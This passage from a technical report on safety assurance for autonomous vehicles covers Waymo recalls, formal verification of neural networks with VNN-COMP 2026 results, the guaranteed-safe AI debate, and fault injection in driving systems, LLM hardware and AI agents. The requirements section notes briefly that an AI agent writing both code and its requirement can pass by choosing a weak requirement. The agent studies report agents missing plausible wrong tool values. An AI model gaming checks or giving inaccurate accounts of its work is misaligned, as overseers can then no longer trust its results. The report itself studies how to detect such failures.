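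A second recall on the same day concerned a crash in May. A Waymo stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. As with the lost cyclist, the car apparently discarded information as soon as something blocked its view.

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software. The company says that it decides whether a new version is safe enough through a *safety case*, an assurance argument based on tests and analysis, and uses the crash record to check its methods afterwards. It has to work this way because a single version may not drive far enough to show whether severe crashes have become more or less common. Suppose one version drives 20 million miles before the next replaces it. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance, so a large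 change in ordinary injuries would soon be obvious. They would have about four crashes with serious injuries, enough to reveal only a drastic change. There would probably be no deaths, whether the new version was better or worse than the old one.

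## What formal verification can prove about a learned component

A mathematical proof, unlike a road test, covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that no tester would think to try. Engineers must redo the proof after each update, but a computer may need only seconds to do it. So far they can prove a good deal about simple properties of small networks, but far less about whether a camera detector will report every pedestrian.

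### The four parts of a claim

A verification claim about a network has four parts:

1. A model of the network, usually its weights and the formula that combines them.
2. A set of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most one brightness level in each pixel.
3. A property, such as "the detector still reports a pedestrian".
4. A proof that the property holds for every input in the set.

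A proof about a detector can be flawless even if the model, the inputs and the property it covers do not match the car on the road. Readers can therefore learn very little from a company's announcement that it has verified its detector until the company also specifies all three.

A program that searches for such proofs is a *verifier*. It is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a *counterexample*, an input in the set that breaks the property. A verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless. Soundness still matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier may lead engineers to approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one may lead them to reject a good one.

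### Bounding a network with two neurons

Most of the networks below use the same on-off neurons as the three-neuron brightness example. The name for their function is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with two such neurons and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose engineers need y to stay at or below 3. They could try thousands of inputs and never see y exceed 2, but they would still have tested only a sample of the possible inputs.

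*Bound propagation* works through the network from input to output and calculates the range of values each part can take. In the simplest version, each range is an interval. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and their sum y is at most 4. This bound is sound but too loose to help. The true maximum is 2, because y equals 2x₁ if both neurons are on, and either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ if only one is on. The interval method overestimates the maximum because it treats the two totals as unrelated, when the first can reach 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1.

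Splitting the inputs by the sign of x₂ removes some of this slack. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, the first total is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 3. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, the first total is at most 1 and the second at most 2, so y is again at most 3. The two cases cover every input, which completes the engineers' proof.

*Branch and bound* repeats this step. The verifier calculates a bound for a region, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the region and calculates a bound for each piece. In this example, cutting the range of x₂ into strips of width w gives a bound of 2 + w. With four strips, the verifier can prove that y is at most 2.5, and with 200 it can prove that y is at most 2.01, but no finite number of strips is enough to prove that y is at most 2. A verifier can instead split on whether each neuron is on or off. Here, this gives four cases. In each case,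 y is a linear formula whose maximum can be calculated exactly, so the verifier can prove that y is at most 2. This method is complete, but n neurons can require up to 2^n cases.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

Here x₂ cancels, which proves that y is at most 3 without any splitting. Using the best such lines after splitting on the sign of x₂ lowers the bound to about 2.67. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the latest annual contest combined linear bounds of this kind with branch and bound, and ran on graphics processors.

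When a property is false, no bound can prove it, so a verifier needs to find a counterexample instead. For example, if the engineers had required y to stay below 1.9, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would be a counterexample because it gives y = 2. Many verifiers search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a method that always quickly found one, or showed that there isn't one, would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

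The standard argument uses one of those problems, 3-SAT, which is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if that condition fails and 0 if it holds. Inputs to a network can also be fractions, so each variable gets a term such as a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of all these neurons and terms, and it can reach zero only if some choice satisfies every condition. A quick way to determine whether a network's output can reach zero would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

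*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that reachability is already hard for networks with a single layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extended this to networks that use only ReLU neurons. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) showed that the opposite problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is hard (coNP-hard) for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A counterexample is short evidence that a property fails, but there is no known way to always give short evidence that a property holds, so some proofs may be extremely long.

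In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The exponent in the new algorithms' running time grows only as n log log n/√(log n), slightly more slowly than n. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) had used the hypothesis to argue that listing every linear piece of a network is essentially the best possible way to verify it. That argument no longer rules out a much better general method.

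The NP-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis. Another result by Froese and colleagues also stands. Under a different standard assumption, it shows that no method can confine the growth in difficulty to the number of inputs alone, even for networks with few inputs. Many of the lost lower bounds may also survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) rederives a long list of them from an older hypothesis that the new algorithms do not contradict. The algorithms also do not help in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type bring no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, a number with some 1,800 digits.

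NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. The 2026 competition included a set of 100 3-SAT puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, rewritten as networks. Four verifiers solved all of them within the time limit. But *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) concludes that adding random noise to the weights does not remove the difficulty, so hard cases are not just a result of unusually exact weights.

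### From aircraft advisories to object detectors

The best-known early target was ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid mid-air collisions. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate a large lookup table of advice in less memory. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes each network as having 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. *Reluplex* (2017) used these networks as its main case study. A typical property to verify might be that the network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

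The original checks took between a few seconds and several days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, and three verifiers solved them all. The winner often needed about two seconds per check. In theory, 300 neurons could have 2^300 on-off patterns, so the progress came from ruling out nearly all of these without examining each one. The verifiers proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of the checks exposed behaviour that broke a desired rule.

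ACAS Xu is an unusually convenient case for formal verification. Every input is a physical quantity, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation as a range of distances and angles, and they can look up the right advice in a table. They can't describe dangerous situations this way for the camera detector, and they have no table of right answers for it.

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 checks on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the checks, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-placed tool solved 92%, the third 79%, and a deliberately simple baseline 46%. These rates depend heavily on which problems are included. Participants vote on the selection, and almost a third of the checks concerned one set of tiny sentence classifiers. The table shows the winner's results on some problems.

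| Network | Parameters | Checks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
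| VGGNet-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The winner solved every check on the largest network, though some of those checks allowed changes to only a few pixels. It left more than a third of the checks unsolved for transformers with one two-thousandth as many parameters. Transformers combine their inputs in more complicated ways, and the organisers of the transformer problem had removed the easy cases. Even the largest network is small by current standards. The "small" models in M3-Test, which answered questions about pictures, had up to 8 billion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as that network.

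The problem closest to the camera detector used a simplified version of YOLO, a common object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. An ordinary high-definition camera image has more than 700 times as many pixels. The property to prove was that, after any permitted small change to the image, at least one of the detector's boxes would still report the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

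### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. The winner gave one, and an early tool called Agate gave 955, mainly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The seven tools other than Agate gave 180 between them. These figures combine false proofs with faulty or missing counterexamples, so they do not give the rate of false proofs. But a verifier is a program that may contain bugs, so engineers need some assurance about it before they rely on it to approve a brake.

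The competition cannot catch every false proof either. The organisers count a proof as correct unless a tool produces a counterexample that passes their check. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. The designers of that problem had already removed nearly all the cases for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the problem may not expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The results do not show whether it had a better method for transformers or whether some of its 200 proofs are false.

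A partial remedy is to plant hard-to-find counterexamples and see which tools still claim a proof. The winner's one wrong answer was on such a problem. A stronger remedy is to make each verifier write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) describes the equivalent contest for ordinary programs, which already includes separate validators that check the evidence behind a verifier's answer.

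### Proofs that include the vehicle

Where the car goes depends on hundreds of successive network outputs and on how the car responds to each, so a proof about one output does not establish its path. A *closed-loop* proof therefore covers the network and a model of the vehicle together.

Suppose a learned controller decides when to brake for a stationary obstacle, and the car can always slow down by 5 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second, it needs 10 metres to stop. A state counts as safe if the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance. If the obstacle is 12 metres away, the controller can keep its speed for another tenth of a second, because 11 metres will remain. At 10.5 metres it has to brake, because another tenth of a second at the same speed would leave only 9.5 metres.

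If a verifier proves that the controller's command in every safe state leads to another safe state, the car can never leave the safe set. Researchers call such a set *invariant*. Invariant sets are useful because a proof about a single step covers an unlimited number of steps.

The cersyve problem in the 2026 competition required proofs of this type for simple control tasks, over the whole range of states, not just near a few examples. The best tools settled all 12 cases, half with proofs and half with counterexamples. Another problem involved a small four-rotor drone flying in two dimensions. The verifier had to show that an energy-like quantity would keep falling, so that the drone would settle at its target. Two tools settled all 80 cases, 68 of them with proofs.

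Without an invariant set, a verifier can calculate where the vehicle might be step by step, up to a time limit. Each calculation normally includes some positions that the vehicle cannot reach, and the next step starts from this enlarged set. If every step makes the set 5% too wide, the set is more than 11 times too wide after 50 steps, and the verifier may be unable to rule out a collision that could never happen.

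Closing the loop is much harder with a camera, because the model then has to include what the camera would record. Some researchers replace the camera with an *image generator*, a network that draws a picture from a few numbers. In one competition problem, a generator draws the road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four more numbers vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then has five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and it checks whether the estimate is always close to the chosen distance. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

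Nobody can specify in pixels the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so this method substitutes the set of all images the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, the proof does not cover that case.

### From the proof to the road

A generator that omits some pedestrians is one example of a wrong model of the environment. A car can also be unsafe despite a valid proof for three other reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

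Some requirements, such as reporting every pedestrian, are ones nobody can write as formal properties. Engineers often prove *local robustness* instead, which means that small changes to a particular image do not change the answer. This is useful protection against adversarial images, which rely on small changes that suddenly reverse the answer. But a stable answer may still be wrong. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image, a robustness proof guarantees that it will also miss that pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

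Even where stability is the right property, each proof covers a tiny range of inputs compared with real variation. The vision-transformer proofs allow each pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255, whereas a cloud passing over the sun can change most pixels by dozens. In another set of 100 cases, of which the winner proved 93, a camera inside a room can move about a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction or rotate by a four-thousandth of a degree. At that scale, covering one metre of movement along a single line would take 50,000 proofs for each scene.

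Robustness to larger changes is harder to prove and harder to train for. Ladner and colleagues give results for classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier. One correctly classified 84% of its test photographs, and for 66% of them a verifier could also prove that no change of up to two levels per pixel would alter the correct answer. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

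A set can also include inputs that could never occur. The sentence classifiers in the table decide, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Each check covers a box around the numbers that represent several rewordings of a sentence. Many points in that box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.

Rounding creates another gap between the proof and the deployed network, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and chips round their results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterwards gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different chips may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the test computer and in the car. Storing the weights in fewer bits to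 save memory changes the network itself.

A cruise-control problem with 50 properties in the 2026 competition shows how rounding can make a verdict unclear. The winner reported 34 proofs, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the competition must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one property. Its rules allow this if the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, which is probably what happened here. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit. If y must stay below 3 and rounding can add at most 0.01, they can prove that y stays below 2.99. Some verifiers also account for rounding directly, though this usually makes them slower.

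No margin in the arithmetic compensates for a wrong model of the vehicle or its surroundings. The competition models the quadrotor's motion with a small network trained to imitate the real motion, so the proof applies to the imitation. In the braking example, the safe set depends on the car being able to slow by 5 metres per second every second. On ice it might slow by only 2, and stopping from 10 metres per second would then take 25 metres instead of 10. The car would hit the obstacle even though every step of the proof was correct.

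### Proving the code around the network

The planner, tracker and brake controller in the braking chain are ordinary programs with contracts that engineers can write down. Proofs about these programs avoid most of these gaps and are especially useful against interaction faults, because engineers do not have to think of the particular combination that causes the fault.

In the example of the cyclist whom the tracker loses behind a lamp post, suppose the detector's contract permits it to lose an object for up to a third of a second, and the car is required to start braking within one second of first detecting a cyclist in its path. A verifier can examine every permitted pattern of detections without anyone specifying what causes the gaps, such as a lamp post or a parked van. It would find that a gap of 0.3 seconds restarts the planner's wait, and that a few such gaps can postpone braking past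 the deadline.

The proof depends on someone writing the right requirement. The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software could have been proved correct against the programmers' specification, which omitted a system-level requirement. Attempting a proof against that omitted requirement would have exposed the fault. The result also depends on the detector meeting its contract. Engineers can prove that the car brakes in time if the detector never loses a cyclist for more than a third of a second, but they still need evidence from tests that the detector meets this condition.

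Proofs about ordinary code and proofs about neural networks need different tools. Programmers often write the first kind in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks each logical step. Daggitt (2026) explains that proof assistants are poorly suited to networks. Even a small network can have tens of millions of parameters, and just writing it down in a proof assistant may crash the program. Engineers therefore use a specialised verifier for the network and a proof assistant for the rest, then join the results. This join is another interface where assumptions can conflict. If the code supplies brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 but the proof about the network assumed 0 to 1, both proofs can be valid without proving anything about the combined system.

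The main obstacle to proving ordinary code correct has been the labour it takes. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, after about 20 person-years. AI can now do much of this work. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes Forge, a system by Wei and colleagues that passes code from a language model through three independent verifiers and has the model revise it. All 15 runs ended with fully verified code, typically after two rounds. By the reasoning used for road tests, a sample this small is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%. But a failed run does little harm, because the verifiers reject the code and the developer can try again.

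*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) identifies the large amount of modelling work as the weakness of formal verification, and a tendency to make things up as the weakness of language-model agents. Agents reduce the modelling work, and a proof checker rejects any invented step, whoever wrote it, so AI suits proofs better than it suits many other safety tasks. *FM Meets AI* gives coding agents direct use of more than 60 verifiers, which previously took expertise to install and run.

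AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving only 56 fewer checks in the main track than the winner, and the organisers found no wrong answers. One of the researchers, Stanley Bak, had already written one of the established verifiers, so this does not show that a novice could have done the same.

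As proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is choosing the right requirement. A proof checker can confirm that the code meets a requirement, but not that the requirement is the one passengers need. An agent that writes both the code and the requirement can easily succeed by choosing a weak requirement, such as "the brake pressure is never negative". A person who understands the car still has to read the requirements, which are normally much shorter than the proofs.

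### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from components to whole AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of proof that none will occur.

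Critics mainly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can at best cover rough approximations of how an AI system behaves in the physical world, and only over short periods. Even an unlikely omission from the model can raise the expected failure rate far above the proven limit. Suppose a proof limits a system to one failure in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something that causes a failure every 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then about one in 100,000 hours, and nearly all of it comes from the possible omission, so proving a lower limit would make no noticeable difference.

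The advocates say that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification, and that where the truth is uncertain it can allow for more possibilities than really exist. In the braking example, engineers could let the car's deceleration be anything between 2 and 8 metres per second squared. The proof would then hold on ice as well, but the car would start braking 25 metres away even on a dry road, where 10 metres or less would be enough. Drivers may switch off a system that brakes so early. The engineers could add a sensor that detects ice so that the car brakes later on dry roads, but then the proof would depend on the sensor.

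This reply works only for quantities that the engineers knew were uncertain, not for those missing from the model. A model can allow for every possible road surface and still leave out the suspension, which makes the camera nod. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a model of all potential future effects relevant to the specification, but no calculation inside the model can confirm that it includes them all.

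How serious this is depends on the system. An emergency brake involves perhaps a few dozen physical quantities, and engineers can compare the model's predictions with measurements on a test track, including tests on ice and with worn suspension. The advocates' method is already close to good engineering practice here, as long as someone keeps checking the assumptions against the real car. A general-purpose AI system that writes messages and runs programs would need a model of how people and other software respond to it. Nobody has shown how to build such a model with limits tight enough to be useful, so the critics have the stronger case there for now.

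## What fault injection shows about the surrounding system

The proof that the car brakes in time for the lost cyclist assumes that the detector meets its contract. A real detector will sometimes violate it, for example by losing a cyclist for a whole second, and engineers need to know what the rest of the car does then. They can find out by causing the failure deliberately. Such experiments can show that a system copes with the errors its testers thought of, but not how often a learned component makes those errors.

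### The parts of an experiment

Suppose a tester deletes a pedestrian from the camera detector's output for half a second while a simulated car approaches a crossing. The *fault model* is the list of faults or errors that the tester assumes can occur, in this case the loss of one object for up to half a second. The *injection point* is the interface between the detector and the tracker. The *workload* is whatever the system is doing at the time, such as driving towards a crossing at 50 kilometres an hour in daylight. The tester also chooses what to measure, perhaps brake pressure and distance to the pedestrian, and compares the measurements with those from a run without the injection.

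Testers usually sort the results into classes:

- *Masked*: the final output is the same as in the reference run.
- *Detected*: the system notices a problem and reports it, switches to a fallback or stops.
- *Silent wrong output*: the output is wrong and nothing raises an alarm.
- *Hazard*: the car enters a dangerous state, such as being too close to a pedestrian to stop.

A hazard can overlap with the other classes. A detected error can be deadly if the computer restarts just as someone steps off the kerb, while a silent error that makes the car brake slightly harder on an empty road does no harm.

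The tester could put a fault inside the detector, for example by changing its code or weights, instead of deleting the pedestrian from the output. The detector then produces whatever errors follow from the fault, which may be none. Injecting an error at the interface always gives the tracker an erroneous input, and it works even if a vendor keeps the detector's internals secret. But the tester has to guess what the detector's wrong outputs would look like.

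Adversarial testing leaves the system unchanged and searches for inputs that make it fail, like the altered stop sign. One success proves that such an input exists, but the success rate mostly reflects how good the search is.

### Four injections into the braking chain

| Injection | Injection point | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit in a weight | Inside the camera detector | Whether the network absorbs the change or a memory check catches it |
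| A missing camera image | Between the camera and the detector | Whether the tracker remembers objects through a gap |
| A message that arrives 0.2 seconds late | Between the detector and the tracker | Whether the tracker allows for the age of its data |
| A confident detection of a pedestrian who is not there | The detector's output | Whether another component stops the car from braking hard for nothing |

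The details of each injection matter as much as its type. In a common 32-bit format, flipping one bit can change a weight of 0.5 to 0.50000006 or to about 1.7 × 10^38, depending on the bit. At 20 images a second, the tracker tolerates one missing image, which leaves a gap of 0.1 seconds, but it deletes the cyclist when five in a row are missing, which leaves a gap of 0.3 seconds. Testers will miss this failure if their fault model allows only one missing image.

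The late message tests an interface that is easy to overlook because every value in the message is correct. At 50 kilometres an hour the car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds, so if the tracker treats the old distance as current, it places a stationary pedestrian 2.8 metres too far away.

Engineers could make the planner ignore any pedestrian that the radar does not confirm. The car would then pass the imaginary-pedestrian test, but it would also ignore real pedestrians whose radar reflections merge with those of a parked van. Testers therefore need to inject faults that hide real pedestrians as well as faults that add imaginary ones, and repeat both sets of tests after changing the rule.

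### What a containment figure means

If the system stops k of n injected errors from escaping, k/n estimates its containment rate for that fault model and workload. If none of 1,000 injected errors escapes, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such errors would escape, provided the tester drew the injections independently from the fault model and the workload. Repeating one injection 1,000 times in a deterministic simulator counts as a single test because every run gives the same result.

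The 0.3% is the share of injected errors that escaped, not a failure rate in use, because the tester caused every error. The failure rate in use is the number of errors per hour multiplied by the share that escape. If the detector makes this kind of error once an hour, a 0.3% escape rate means one uncontained error every 333 hours. If it makes one every 1,000 hours, the same escape rate means one every 333,000 hours. Injection doesn't measure how often the errors occur in use, so engineers need other evidence for that.

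Testers also need to know the mix of errors the detector makes in real use. Suppose a tester injects 950 missing images and 50 imaginary pedestrians, and the car contains all of the missing images and 30 of the imaginary pedestrians. It has contained 98% of the injected errors. If the detector's real errors are half missing images and half imaginary pedestrians, the car will contain only 80% of the real errors.

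The number of injected faults, n, can overstate the evidence about the surrounding system, because many faults never produce an error outside the component. If 600 of 1,000 injected faults have no effect on the detector's output, only the other 400 test the tracker and planner. If none of those 400 escapes, the upper bound on the escape rate is 0.75%, instead of the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000.

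### How realistic injected errors are

Many tools for testing interfaces flip a bit or make a component return an error code. In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) investigated whether software bugs cause errors like these. They studied three widely used program libraries: a database, a file compressor and a reader for structured documents. Mature libraries have too few known bugs for such a study, so the researchers made 2,957 small changes to the code, such as removing a condition or an assignment, copying the types and proportions of bugs that programmers had found in released software. The "actual" errors in the title therefore came from imitation bugs. For each change, the researchers compared the data that the library passed to the main program with the data from a fault-free run.

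About 62% of the changes had no visible effect. When a change corrupted data, the corruption fitted within 8 bytes, the size of one memory word, in fewer than 40% of cases. The median size was 50 to 110 bytes, depending on the library. In 75% of the cases where a function returned a wrong value, it had also corrupted data in memory. A tool that only changes the returned value leaves the rest of the data intact, so its errors are easier to survive than most of those in the study.

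A 2020 follow-up by Natella, Winter and colleagues, *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, repeated the comparison with 10,287 imitation bugs in ten programs. Errors reached the interface in 31.8% of runs, or 55.6% excluding bugs with no visible effect. Of the runs with corrupted data, an error signal or both, 46% had only corrupted data, 38% had only an error signal, and 16% had both. Testing with error codes alone would therefore miss the largest group.

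Many of the wrong values were special values such as 0 or 1, or were close to the correct value, while flipped bits were uncommon. If the correct distance is 20 metres, a tracker can reject a value of 10^38 metres more easily than one of 21 metres, so injecting only extreme values can make the tracker look better than it is.

Both studies imitated bugs in ordinary C and C++ code that runs one step at a time. They provide little evidence about late messages and none about a camera detector's mistakes, which programmers don't introduce. For detectors too, testers probably have to compare the injected errors with real ones before using k/n to predict containment on the road.

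### The A320 recall

Flipping bits is a realistic model of what radiation does to electronics, though it may be a poor imitation of software bugs. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. Passengers were hurt, and the aircraft diverted to Tampa. Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of the A320 family. About 6,000 aircraft needed a modification before they could return to normal service.

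The suspected component was a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. For most of the affected aircraft, the remedy was to reinstall the previous version of the computer's software, which took a few hours. Some researchers doubted that the Sun was the cause, because its activity that day was unremarkable, and suggested a cosmic ray, which can also flip a bit.

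This case involved no learned component. Designers of flight computers expect particles to flip bits, and the earlier software was acceptable on the same hardware. By Airbus's account, then, the danger came from the combination of corrupted data and the newer software, which makes it an interaction fault. Fault injection could have exposed it only if testers had corrupted the right data in the new version at the right moment. Good results from the old version would not have shown that the new one was safe.

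### Random and targeted faults in driving systems

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, which was designed to choose the right moment to inject a fault. The researchers tried it in simulated traffic on two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Apollo 3.0. Both systems are now old, but the experiment still illustrates well how much k/n depends on the choice of faults.

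The researchers first injected faults at random. Over several weeks and 5,000 experiments, none led to a hazard, which they defined as coming within a metre of an obstacle or leaving the lane. The systems recalculated their commands several times a second, so new sensor data soon replaced a corrupted value. Other software smoothed out sudden changes. However, 7.35% of the faults injected into the graphics processor crashed or froze the driving software. The researchers expected a backup system to handle these cases but did not test one.

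DriveFI then searched for dangerous combinations. It calculated the car's safety margin (the distance it could travel without a collision minus the distance it needed to stop) and used a statistical model to predict which faults would reduce that margin to zero or less. In one example, another car changed lanes and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI tripled the throttle command at that moment, and the car could no longer stop in time.

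Testing all 98,400 faults on the researchers' list would have taken 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards when the researchers ran them. All 460 fell within 68 of the 7,200 moments in the simulated drives. Measured containment was 100% for the random faults and 18% for the targeted ones. Neither figure predicts containment on the road, where faults are not timed to hit the worst moments but may last longer than the random ones did.

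DriveAV coped better than Apollo when the researchers removed an obstacle from the list of detected objects. DriveAV had a separate network that detected free road, so it could avoid the space the obstacle occupied without identifying what was there.

### Hardware corruption in large models

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to large language models, which run on similar graphics processors. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, they flipped bits in the processor's instructions while six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters were answering. On average, one flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of doing this, eight flips would do it in 85.9% of runs (1 − 0.783^8), so there is little sign here that the flips made each other worse.

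Most of the abnormal runs were crashes, often because a corrupted memory address pointed to an illegal location. Silent changes included any change in the output, even harmless rewording, and their rate depended heavily on which bit flipped. It was below 1% for the least significant bits but reached about 24% in two of the model families for the bit that most affects a number's size.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit only in a weight or an intermediate result, so they could not corrupt the addresses behind many of the crashes. Across three models and 13 tasks, average accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. The timing of the fault mattered here too. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5% when a calculation went wrong while the model was generating its first word. The same kind of fault later in the answer had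 no effect, because the model had already output yes or no.

In the camera detector, a corrupted intermediate result would normally spoil one image, while a corrupted weight would affect every image until the computer reloaded it. Engineers who injected only corrupted intermediate results would learn little about whether the tracker can cope with a corrupted weight.

Hardware can also corrupt a model during training, and the damage then becomes part of its weights. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service, so the faults were real rather than injected. Most of the errors were small, but they could still lead to different final weights, and some caused sudden jumps in the *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

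An error that causes only a small jump in the loss can still do a lot of damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into different parts of two small models during training. Errors in the calculations that decide which earlier words the model attends to barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest deviations at the end. Testers who stopped observing after a few steps would have classed some of the most harmful errors as nearly masked. TrainSDC does these calculations twice and compares the results. This and its other checks add 1.7% to 6.8% to the running time. The method in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) instead looks for suspicious weight updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. It worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than today's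 leading ones.

### Faulty tools and messages in agent systems

For an AI agent, the natural place to inject a fault is a tool's reply. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials of six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, one tool call either failed because of a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter, or returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

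The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. They reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the tools produce genuine errors. Compared with that baseline, wrong values raised the detection rate half as much as explicit errors did. Asking the agents to check every result made no difference. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may notice more.

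Reference runs are especially important for agents because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool reduced this to 39.9%, but the effects of the other three faults were within the normal variation. Without the fault-free runs, a tester would have attributed that variation to the faults.

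*AgentCheck* (2026) isolates the effect of changing one tool response by replaying all the others unchanged. It also found that the main weakness across five agent configurations was wrong data returned without an error, rather than crashes. Testers can corrupt the messages between agents as well. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes MAS-FIRE, a tool that rewrites agents' responses and reroutes their messages.

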